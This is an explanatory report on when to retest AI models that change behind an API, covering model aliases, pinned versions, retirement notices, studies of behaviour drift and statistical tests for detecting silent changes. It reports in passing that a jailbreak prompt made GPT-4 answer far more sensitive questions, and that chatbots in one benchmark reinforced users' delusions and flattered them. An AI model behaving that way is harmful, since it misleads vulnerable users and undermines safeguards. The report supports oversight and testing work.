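# When to reassess AI systems that change behind an API: fixed review dates compared with event triggers

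## What can change behind an API, and what does it mean to reassess it?

An application programming interface (API) lets one piece of software send requests to another. Most organisations that use a large AI model do so through an API. Their software sends text or images over the internet to a model running on someone else's computers, and the model returns an answer. The company that serves the model is the provider. It is often also the developer that trained the model, but Amazon and Google, for example, sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their own cloud services. An organisation that builds a product on a provider's model is a deployer.

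Before people rely on an AI system, a deployer normally checks that it does the job, the developer or an outside evaluator checks whether it could help someone do serious harm, and a regulator may want to see the results. Those results describe the system as it was when tested. The provider can later change what runs behind the API, with or without telling anyone, and the results may then no longer apply. The testers therefore need a rule for when to test again, which can be based on fixed dates or on certain events. Which works better depends on what can change and who can notice.

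### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks an insurer's chat assistant whether her policy covers a burst pipe. The insurer's own software, called the harness, first adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the customer never sees), earlier messages, default settings, and a list of tools the model may use, such as a search of the policy documents. It then sends the question and these additions to an endpoint, which is one model as offered by one provider at one API address.

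On the provider's side, a router decides which machines, and in some services which of several models, will handle the request. Safety filters, usually smaller models that recognise dangerous or forbidden material, check the input and the answer. Serving software converts the words and any images into numbers and runs them through the model's weights, the billions of values that training produced. Storing each weight in fewer bits saves money but makes the arithmetic less precise. The model produces a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Sampling logic picks one fragment, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. If the output includes a tool call, the harness runs the tool and sends the result back for another round.

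| Layer | Who can change it | Who normally hears about it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer | All customers, if the new weights get a new name; readers of the changelog, if an existing name moves to them |
| System prompt | The deployer; also the provider, if it adds instructions of its own | The deployer's staff for their own prompt; seldom any outsider for the provider's |
| Safety filters | The provider; the deployer for any it adds | Seldom anyone outside the company that made the change |
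| Routing between models | The provider | Customers, if the provider announces a redirect |
| Numerical precision | The provider | Seldom anyone outside |
| Serving software and hardware | The provider | Readers of the changelog, when the provider thinks the effect worth mentioning |
| Harness | The deployer; the provider, where it runs the harness as a service | The deployer's staff; readers of the changelog for a provider-run harness |

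In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name. But it warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, and that these updates occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. A customer who sees an unexpected difference under a stable name should suspect these components first.

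OpenAI's *Changelog* gives dated examples from 2026. On 3 February, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers by reworking its serving software, and said the weights were the same. On 25 September, it fixed a fault in how its software encoded images for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two models it had released three days earlier. The fault had made the models worse at understanding images, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. After a smaller fix of the same sort to GPT-5.4 in March, it had told customers they didn't need to do anything. The fault affected the results of anyone who tested the two GPT-6 models on images in those three days. Improvements can also put an assessment out of date, and they are more worrying than declines for someone checking for dangerous abilities.

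Control of the harness can also move from the deployer to the provider. On 10 September OpenAI opened a public beta in which it runs the harness for customers' agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps), including the step that condenses a long conversation to fit the model's context window. On 30 October it changed the default for that step. Monitoring can change too. For GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, OpenAI runs checks for misaligned behaviour during agent work, and these can stop a conversation for review. An outsider who tests Astra as an agent through the API is therefore testing the model and the monitor together.

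All of those changes appeared in a public log. A silent change is one that the provider does not announce to users when it happens. Behaviour drift is a difference over time in how a system responds under the same name, which an outsider can measure whether or not the provider announced a change.

### Pinned versions, aliases and retirement

Customers can get some protection from changes by using a pinned version, which is a model name, usually with a date in it, that the provider says will keep pointing to the same model. An alias is a name that the provider may point to a newer version. On 13 January 2026, OpenAI moved the alias `gpt-realtime-mini` to a snapshot from December 2025 and told customers which dated name to use if they wanted to go back to the October one. OpenAI changes the model behind another alias, `chat-latest`, much more often. It introduced that alias on 5 May 2026 and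 had replaced the model five times by 24 November, at intervals of 23 to 62 days. A deployer that tested `chat-latest` every three months would have tested a different model each time. Product names identify a model even less precisely. On 28 May, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and in the API without changing its name.

It is hard to tell from a model's name whether it is a pinned version or an alias. Anthropic treats `claude-sonnet-4-6` as a pinned version, while the similarly named `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the most recent dated snapshot. Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with the 4.6 generation, and calls it a common misconception that the newer undated names can point to different versions over time. OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to lock in one version so that behaviour stays consistent, yet the only snapshot listed in *GPT-6 Astra*, its reference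 page for the model, is the undated `gpt-6-astra`.

Google has changed its naming convention. In September 2025, according to Google's *Gemini models*, an undated name such as `gemini-2.0-flash` pointed to the latest stable version, and customers who wanted a fixed version had to add a number such as 001. Google now gives the undated `gemini-3.6-flash` as its example of a stable name and says stable models "usually don't change", which is a weaker commitment than Anthropic's. Names that contain "latest" switch to each new release, and Google promises two weeks' notice by email only if the change would break customers' software. It makes no promise of stability for experimental models.

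Providers also retire pinned versions. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, at least three months for specialised variants, and perhaps only two weeks for previews, with an exception for safety or compliance. But it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October 2026 that the model would shut down on 14 January 2027, and its table of retirements lists no reason for the shorter period. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for public models, and Claude Opus 4.5 got exactly 60. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it expects to retire each current model, in most cases a year after release, so a deployer can plan ahead. Anthropic's dates do not bind Amazon or Google where they run Claude on their own platforms, so the same model can disappear from one endpoint before another.

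In its guide to model names, Google sets a minimum notice period of two weeks for preview models and no minimum for stable ones. On its separate cloud platform, as of May 2026, Google announced a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version was out, and closed the old model to new users a month before retiring it.

How a provider handles requests to a retired model matters as much as how much notice it gives. When Anthropic or OpenAI retires a model, requests to it fail, so deployers notice. Google sometimes redirects requests to another model instead. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on 13 August 2026, with an introductory price that was to run until the end of December. On 8 October, 56 days after the release, it declared the model deprecated and began automatically redirecting requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its changelog has no earlier warning.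 A deployer that had prudently chosen a specific version would have kept receiving answers, but from a different model. Google had done much the same with Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March, eleven days after announcing the shutdown.

The notice period is also the last chance to run the old and new models side by side. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests against both models before they switch, and Anthropic advises thorough testing well before the retirement date. Once the old model is retired, a deployer can compare the new one only with old outputs it has kept. Providers can also withdraw testing tools. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation platform.

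### Three kinds of reassessment

Reassessment means retesting a system and judging again whether its risks are acceptable. The amount of work involved varies widely.

The smallest reassessment is a regression test. The deployer reruns a fixed set of requests and compares the new answers with the old ones or with a marking scheme. For the insurer, the set might be 300 real questions with known correct answers. Once the set exists, a run takes minutes to a few hours and needs little human attention. It can show that the assistant has begun to misread policies, but it can't reveal an ability that the set doesn't test.

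An evaluation of dangerous capabilities tests whether a model could, for example, break into a computer network unaided or help a novice make a biological weapon. The work is in elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and further training that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Rerunning an existing automated suite may take a few days, while a new evaluation with fresh elicitation or human participants takes weeks.

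A full judgement of risk combines those results with an assessment of how well the safeguards hold, who has access, and how severe and likely the harm could be. A person with authority then has to accept or refuse the remaining risk. The drafting, review and argument usually take weeks to months. All these figures are rough orders of magnitude, and a team that can reuse earlier work will be quicker, but the durations still differ too much for one timetable to suit all three. Any deployer can run a regression test every night, whereas a full judgement that takes two months may be out of date by the time somebody signs it.

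### Dates, events and mixtures

Under calendar-based reassessment, the tester repeats the assessment at fixed intervals, whatever has happened in between. Setting the schedule requires no information about the system, but if the provider changes something the day after a quarterly review, the tester won't examine the change for three months.

Under event-triggered reassessment, the tester starts work when a condition named in advance comes true. Naming it in advance matters because a team that decides case by case will find reasons to put the work off. Event triggers can lead to reassessment much sooner than a fixed schedule would, and they spare the tester pointless reviews, but they fail completely if nobody notices the event. Under a mixed policy, the tester reassesses when a named event occurs or when a fixed time has passed since the last assessment, whichever comes first. Under another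 mixed policy, the tester runs cheap tests on a schedule and runs an expensive one when a cheap test gives a bad result.

Events fall into four classes. An update is a change to any layer in the table above. A capability jump means the system can do markedly more than it could at the last assessment. Capability jumps often come with new weights, but they don't have to. On 1 September 2026, for example, Google gave three Flash models already on the market a new way to process video, in which the model retrieves transcripts, frames or audio as needed. A jump can also occur when users find a better way to prompt an unchanged model.

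An incident is a harm or a near miss involving this system or a similar one. The last class is a change in the world outside the system. For example, teenagers start using an assistant designed for adults, someone publishes a new method for getting past safety filters, or a legislature passes a law. Such changes alter the risk even though the model gives the same answers as before.

An event calls for the full procedure only if the change is material, meaning large enough that nobody can still rely on the earlier assessment.

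### Who can see the event

The provider has the most information, because it knows when it has changed the weights, filters, routing or precision and can look for patterns of misuse across all its customers. A developer whose model runs on another company's cloud may lack some of this information. Neither the provider nor the developer sees much of what deployers build around the model or what people do with its answers, so the provider may learn of harm inside the insurer's business late or never.

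The deployer knows its own harness, holds records of requests, answers, refusals and complaints, and will often be the first to learn of an incident in its product. It sees only the effects of the provider's layers and what the provider announces about them. OpenAI partly addresses this with a documented response field, `system_fingerprint`, which represents the backend configuration and lets customers see when it has changed.

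Providers are phasing out other features that help testers compare runs. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each fragment of text, and testers lower it to make runs easier to compare. Google deprecated the setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the version of its API dated 21 October. OpenAI does not allow a custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra. It also does not return that model's log probabilities, which show how likely each fragment was and can reveal shifts too small to show in the text.

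An outside evaluator, such as a government institute or a university group, usually sees the least. It can put its own questions to the model through the public API, in its own harness, but it does not see the insurer's system prompt or customers, and it learns of most incidents from the press or public reports. Some evaluators have agreements with developers that give them early or deeper access, but that access may cover the model before release and not the service months later. Evaluators can also miss retirement notices. OpenAI and Anthropic email customers who are actively using the model, so a group that tested it in spring and then stopped has to check the documentation itself.

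Customers can see changes in the outside world, such as a new law or a published attack, as easily as the provider can. The other classes of change are less visible to them, so triggers for those have to use something the customer can observe. For example, an insurer can't see when the provider alters its safety filters, but it can start a review when the share of refused requests moves by more than two percentage points in a week.

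## How much does the behaviour of hosted models change over time?

Researchers measure change in a hosted model by sending it the same requests on two dates and comparing the answers. The meaning of a difference depends largely on which model name they used. Two dated snapshots are openly different models, so a difference between them shows how much one update can change the answers. If the researchers used an alias, the provider had reserved the right to switch the model behind it. Only a difference under a pinned version goes against what customers expect. Even an unchanged model will give some different answers the second time, because its output is partly random.

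### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared openly different versions of two OpenAI models, the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers gave each snapshot the same questions, kept the default system prompt and set the temperature to 0.1 to limit randomness. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what random guessing would score, while GPT-3.5's improved.

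| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Sensitive questions: answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Programming problems: code passes as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Programming problems: code passes once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

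The prompt for the prime number test included an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's March version followed it, in answers that averaged 638 characters. The June version did not follow it, gave answers averaging four characters, and called almost every number composite. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so about three quarters of the fall in accuracy came from the June version no longer working step by step when instructed to.

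Other tests also showed large shifts. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion-poll questions in March and 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them both times, but 27% of its answers changed. To see how much of that was chance, Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 version twice. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so most of the 27% reflected a difference between the versions rather than chance.

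On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed as it corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. A deployer that tracks only the total score of a regression test would miss most of these changes.

### Lost capability and changed behaviour

In the first version of the paper, all 500 numbers in the prime-number test were prime. GPT-4's score fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, a drop that Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* used as its opening example. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to the test in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite. The March version therefore scored well on a test made up only of primes and the June version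 scored badly, although neither version actually checked the numbers. In March, GPT-4 listed the possible factors but skipped the divisions.

The revised paper, which uses a balanced set, still reports 84% accuracy for the March version. The choice of composites probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30, so that no shortcut would work. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. More than four in five composites in that range are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which is easy to see from the digits, so a model could do well on them without being able to test harder numbers.

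The more lasting part of the criticism is the distinction between a model's capabilities, which are what it can do if given the right prompt, and its behaviour, which is what it does with the prompt it gets. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, models acquire capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which developers don't repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning is cheaper, happens regularly, and mostly affects behaviour. They therefore expect a served model's behaviour to vary a lot while its capabilities stay about the same, and they saw nothing in the 2023 results to contradict that.

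In the programming test, GPT-4 began in June to put formatting marks around its code, although the prompt asked for code only. The marks stopped the code from running, but with them removed, GPT-4 solved more problems than in March. A customer whose software ran the output directly would have seen a working product break, even though the model had become better at programming.

A deployer therefore needs to track how the model behaves on the prompts it actually receives, even if some other prompt would bring the old answers back. For someone assessing dangerous capabilities, those other prompts matter. GPT-4's June version answered only 5 of 100 sensitive questions, down from 21 in the earlier version, but it answered 31 when the researchers wrapped each question in a popular jailbreak. The drop reflects a greater reluctance to answer and is little evidence of what the model knew.

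The expectation that capabilities will stay the same also depends on the provider serving the same base model. It is unreliable for an alias such as `chat-latest`, because OpenAI often replaces the whole model behind it.

### Changes under an alias

Testing a service on two dates can show that it changed but not when. In *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) sent the same 1,000 questions to the alias `gpt-3.5-turbo` three times a day from 5 March 2023 and measured how much the wording of its answers overlapped with human reference answers. From 207 days of records, they found that the service had changed in steps.

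The average score was 0.282 until 23 March, 0.296 from then until 27 June, and 0.246 from 28 June to early October. The first change was 17 times its standard error (the typical size of chance differences between two such averages), and the second was 142 times. When Tu and colleagues split each of the two later periods in half, the halves differed by about one standard error or less. The dates of these changes fit OpenAI's practice at the time, which was to move the alias about two weeks after releasing a new version.

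So for 96 days after the March step, repeated tests of this kind would have found nothing new, and then the service changed overnight. Word overlap is a crude measure, though, and other behaviour could have changed while the score stayed level. Each month, the group also ran about 38,700 questions covering 20 tasks. Most scores moved by less than a tenth from one month to the next, but the score on one standard reading comprehension test fell from 58 in March to 48 in April, and to 44 by September.

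A more worrying change under an alias concerns users' mental health. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) studied whether chatbots feed delusions and conspiracy theories. It builds on SpiralBench, a benchmark in which a second model plays a trusting, suggestible user for 20 turns. A grader marks each of the chatbot's replies for negative behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion or flattering the user, and positive behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help. The grader also rates the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

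SpiralBench's own run in mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 launched, found about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour in ChatGPT-5 through the API. Kirgis and colleagues tested it again in early October and found more positive than negative behaviour, by a similar margin.

The two runs were reasonably comparable. Kirgis and colleagues limited the August data to the 14 opening prompts they used themselves, and they used GPT-5's grades for both dates. Both runs also included GPT-4o, an older model, and its scores were roughly the same each time. A change in the grader or the simulated user is therefore unlikely to have caused the reversal.

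But 14 conversations is a small sample, and different people ran the two tests. The simulated user reacts to what the chatbot says, so a small early difference can grow over 20 turns. The size of the reversal also depends on the grader. Human graders who scored the October conversations found 5.05 points of positive behaviour per turn against 1.95 of negative, a ratio of about 2.6. They agreed with GPT-5 on the direction, but their ratio was far below tenfold.

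The model name, `gpt-5-chat-latest`, was an alias that, according to OpenAI, pointed to whatever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using at the time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the behaviour changed although the version stayed the same. They did show that a switch behind an alias can overturn a safety finding in less than two months. In this case the service had improved, so anyone still relying on the August result would have been warning people about a problem that had largely gone. The name would also have stayed the same if the service had got worse.

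### Changes under a pinned version

Pinning should prevent such surprises, and *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether it does over a full year. Models acting as a venture investor read a startup pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much, in euros. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name, gender and university varied, giving 216 profiles. Each run put every profile to the model 25 times, for 5,400 calls. The pinned version `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` got identical prompts on 14 September 2025, on 14 September 2026, and again five weeks later to check for short-term variation.

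In the first run, founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua received about €17,000 (0.47 standard deviations) more than otherwise identical founders from less prestigious universities. A year later the gap was about €13,000 (0.37 standard deviations), and five weeks after that it was 0.38 standard deviations. An advantage for French names over white American ones had shrunk from 0.30 standard deviations to nothing.

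Facchini measured nine such effects. If nothing had changed, differences this large across all nine would appear in about 1 in 200 repetitions. But none of the nine differences is convincing by itself on the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names as the sample instead of the thousands of calls. For three of the effects, including that of gender, the change over a year was at most about twice the change over five weeks.

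The records are also incomplete because the 2025 run did not save the model name that OpenAI's server returned. Only the stored program code shows which model answered. The result is decent evidence of a modest change under a pinned model name. Even if the code identifies the right model, though, the answers cannot show whether OpenAI changed the weights or something around them.

Replacing a model can change its behaviour much more. Of the four models in the 2025 audit, only GPT-4.1 was still available in the same way a year later. Facchini compared all four with their providers' newer models and found that each pair differed. DeepSeek's older model funded graduates of elite universities more often than others, by 7 percentage points, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. In the newer model, the gap in funding rates was 33 points, while the gap in amounts had fallen to about €9,000.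 An auditor who checked only the amounts would have concluded that most of the bias had disappeared.

Most models with pinned names held steady over five weeks. GPT-4.1 and the current DeepSeek and Mistral models showed no reliable change, but Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, which passes the strictest test. By Anthropic's naming rules, `claude-fable-5-1` is a pinned version, so its weights should not have changed. In the October run, the first five repetitions took 48 minutes and the other twenty took only 18, and the sums varied more widely than in September. A difference in routing or serving could explain the change, but a single repeat isn't enough to confirm that.

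The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show why a difference between two runs may not be drift. Its preference halved in the same five weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17, but in September it had risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of one run. Facchini treats this model as unstable and does not count the fall as drift.

Random variation between answers can look like drift in other tests too. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) re-sent thousands of identical prompts about moral dilemmas. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer in 97.5% of cases after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 98.8% after two. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the figure was 85.6% after three to fourteen days, but its average position moved by only 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1 because the changes in individual answers largely cancelled out. A deployer that rechecked ten Luna prompts should therefore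 expect one or two different answers even if the model hadn't changed. However, Huang also documents behavioural drift under an unchanged model identifier.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports scores that several chatbots repeatedly gave presidential actions in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. For four model settings from Google and Anthropic, scores 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points by which those settings differed from other models on the same day. Part of the 25-day difference is ordinary variation between runs, since the measure compares single answers, and part may reflect news, since the chatbots could search the web. Scores on a minority of questions changed much more than the average.

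### Differences between providers

The same weights can also give customers different services on the same day. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and serve. They used request logs, compatibility tests, prices and speed measurements collected in the last quarter of 2025. They conclude that a model's name does not identify what a customer is buying, because model variant, context capacity, reliability and speed all depend on the provider and can vary over time.

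A model's behaviour can also depend on how it is accessed. When Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o, it showed 12.7 points of negative behaviour per turn through the API and 7.4 in the ChatGPT interface. Citing *Model Equality Testing* (2025), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, they also warn that researchers who use an API may not know how the provider has configured the model.

To show that a hosted model has drifted, a tester has to measure the same endpoint twice, at different times. A difference between two hosts of the same model is not enough. One host may have stored the weights at low precision since the first day, while another has always used full precision. Their answers may differ, but neither service has changed, and an assessment of either still holds for that endpoint.

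A customer whose requests move from one host to the other sees this difference as a change in the model's behaviour. Requests can move when an intermediary picks the cheapest host for each one, or when a host stops serving a model, as Together AI did with DeepSeek-V3.1 on its serverless platform in May 2026. A deployer that uses event triggers should therefore count a change of host as an update, even if the model's name and published weights stay the same.

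### Safety-relevant behaviour and measurement error

Large changes in behaviour within two or three months are well documented for new model versions and for aliases. The changes measured under pinned names are mostly smaller and harder to distinguish from random variation.

The evidence on safety is thin. It comes mainly from Chen and colleagues' 100 sensitive questions, with one jailbreak, and the 14 conversations in each of Kirgis and colleagues' runs. None of these studies tested the same hosted model at two dates for dangerous capabilities such as breaking into computer networks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that a 2026 study by Naser tracked changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. Like the 2023 comparison of GPT-4 snapshots, Naser's study compared openly different versions.

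Kaplan reviewed five studies that looked for drift from the outside, including those by Naser, Chen, Tu and Kirgis, and found that none stated how small a change it could detect. Without that figure, "no change found" may only mean that the test was too coarse. Facchini's audit, published a month later, gives the figure for two runs of GPT-4.1. It could reliably detect a change of about 0.10 standard deviations in the effect of an elite university, and 0.16 to 0.17 in the effects of a founder's origin. The audit measured a fall of 0.10 in the university effect over the year, which is right at the limit for that effect.

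## How can outsiders detect a silent change, and how far can the alarm be trusted?

A customer who suspects a silent change can use a two-sample test to check whether the same system produced the answers from before and after. The test starts from the assumption that nothing changed, so each possible answer was as likely before as after. The p-value is the probability that, under this assumption, chance alone would make the two sets of answers differ at least as much as they do. If it falls below a level fixed in advance, often 5%, the test raises an alarm.

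*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes auditing a hosted model by comparing its answers with a second sample. That sample can come from the same endpoint at an earlier date, to test for drift, or from published weights that the auditor runs privately, to test whether the host serves the model it advertises. Either test can give a false alarm or miss a real change. The auditor controls the rate of false alarms by fixing the significance level in advance. The test's power, the share of real changes it catches, grows with the number of answers and the size of the change.

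### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

An unchanged model often gives different answers to the same request, so outsiders can't detect a change just by checking whether the answer is identical. Part of this variation is deliberate, because the model picks each fragment of text (a token) partly by chance. At a temperature of zero, it should always pick the most likely token. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that even at this setting, OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time, and Meta's llama3.1-8b did so less than a tenth of the time.

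The rest of the variation comes from rounding. A computer rounds the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) recounts an argument by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab that changes in batch size are often the main cause. The same batch may give exactly the same result every time, but customers can't choose which batch a request lands in, so the answer can depend on how busy the server is.

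*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of rounding by running the same prompts alongside different sets of other prompts on four small open-weight models. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. Rounding therefore matters most when no next token is nearly certain, but a single different token can change the rest of a long answer.

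Providers can remove this noise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that 50 repeated trials with ordinary serving software produced between 1 and 18 distinct outputs, depending on the prompts and settings, while a deterministic mode always produced just one. Customers of an ordinary API can't remove the noise, so they need a test that allows for it.

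### Log-probability tracking

Gao and colleagues' own method, the model equality test, compares two sets of whole answers. It counts the positions at which pairs of answers match, then checks whether answers from different sets match at fewer positions than answers from the same set. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, it detected reduced numerical precision and hidden watermarks in a median of 77.4% of trials. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions of the same weights.

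Some APIs offer a richer signal. Along with each token they return log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens at that point. A one-token answer then carries between 5 and 20 numbers as well as the token itself. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, turned this into a test with five steps:

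1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output with its log probabilities. Do this several times, and again at a later date.
2. List every token that appears in any response. Where a response leaves one out, fill in the lowest log probability in that response, since the true value can't be higher.
3. Average the log probabilities of each token within each set.
4. For each token, take the absolute difference between its two averages. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
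5. Shuffle all the responses together, deal them into two random groups of the original size and calculate S again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one.

As an invented example, suppose only three tokens appear. Their average log probabilities are −0.40, −1.50 and −2.70 in the first set and −0.46, −1.38 and −2.79 in the second. The differences are 0.06, 0.12 and 0.09, so S is 0.09. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles reach 0.09, the p-value is 0.003 and the test raises an alarm. The shuffling in step 5, known as a permutation test, accounts for noise without a theory of how it behaves, because if the log probabilities vary a lot between identical requests, the shuffled groups will differ a lot too.

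The letter "x" could reveal a change in, say, medical advice, because training on one subject also affects a model's output on others. Fine-tuning usually adjusts weights throughout the model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code and could detect the change from how it continued Wikipedia passages.

Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise to them, in amounts from tiny to drastic. They then compared how accurately log-probability tracking, the model equality test and a plain accuracy test on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions detected the changes.

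| Method | Sent in each round | Area under the ROC curve (95% interval) | Cost of hourly rounds for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 100 questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality test | 25 prompts, with answers of 50 tokens | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x", with an answer of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |

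The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of real changes a test detects against the share of unchanged models it wrongly flags, at every alarm threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen changed model gets a higher test statistic than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The intervals for log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so these results don't firmly establish which is more accurate overall, but their costs clearly differ, by a factor of more than 2,000. The model equality test's low score is partly excusable, because many of the alterations were subtler than those it was designed to detect. Accuracy differed widely on small changes. Log-probability tracking reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in a thousand, while the algebra questions needed one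 in sixteen and the model equality test needed half.

The yearly costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one round of sampling an hour. Each test in the table compared ten rounds with ten others, so collecting the data for one comparison at that rate takes 20 hours.

The bigger obstacle is access to log probabilities. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned them. OpenAI does not return them for GPT-6 Astra.

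### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) showed how to get nearly the same sensitivity from the text alone. The method looks for border inputs, which are prompts where the model's two most likely tokens have almost equal probability.

Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate a score. At temperature T, the ratio between the probabilities of tokens A and B is e^((score of A − score of B)/T). If the two scores are equal, each token comes up half the time. If a tiny change to the model then raises A's score by 0.01, A's share at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, A's share rises to 73%. At a temperature of 0.001, it exceeds 99.99%, so an input that used to give a mixture of two answers now almost always gives the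 same one.

Lowering the temperature makes the test less sensitive for a prompt with one clearly most likely answer, because the model gives that answer both before and after a small change. Chauvin and colleagues proved that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero for these prompts, but grows without limit for prompts whose top answers are exactly tied, under almost any small change to the weights.

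Exact ties should almost never happen, but limited precision and the noise from batching make them common enough for this method to work, even though the same noise spoils a simple comparison of answers. The tester finds border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. With up to 1,000 prompts per endpoint, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints.

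The full method, black-box border input tracking (B3IT), collects 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs and later collects three new answers to each. On a wider set of altered models than in the earlier benchmark, it had an area under the curve of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly tests. The best other text-only method scored 0.61 at about the same price.

This method has an access problem too, because it depends on the temperature setting that providers are phasing out. The first tokens of some reasoning models are also hidden, so Chauvin and colleagues could not use the method at all on two Amazon endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

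Testers can instead collect many ordinary answers to very simple questions. Models asked to pick a random number, letter or colour give some answers more often than others, and the most frequent answers differ from model to model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used five such questions to check whether resellers of model access pass requests to the advertised model. They collected 1,000 reference answers per question from a trusted endpoint, then 50 per question for each audit. They compared the two sets of counts for each question with a standard test and combined the five p-values into one.

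The method clearly separated nearly every one of the 16 models tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, from every substitute. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models that Miao and colleagues priced. A customer could use an endpoint's own earlier answers as the reference and run the audit daily for about $1 to $18 a year. But the experiments replaced whole models, so they don't show whether the method would catch one light round of fine-tuning.

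### Two field studies

Both teams led by Chauvin also watched commercial endpoints, mostly without knowing when the providers had changed something. Adding up how long each team watched its endpoints gives a total in endpoint-years, so the two studies' results can be compared as rates.

| | Log-probability tracking | Border inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | 189 | 53 |
| Period | More than four months in 2025 | 23 days in early 2026 |
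| Sampling | Hourly | Daily |
| Endpoint-years | 42.8 | 3.3 |
| Suspected changes | 37 | 8 |
| Changes per endpoint-year | 0.86 | 2.4 |

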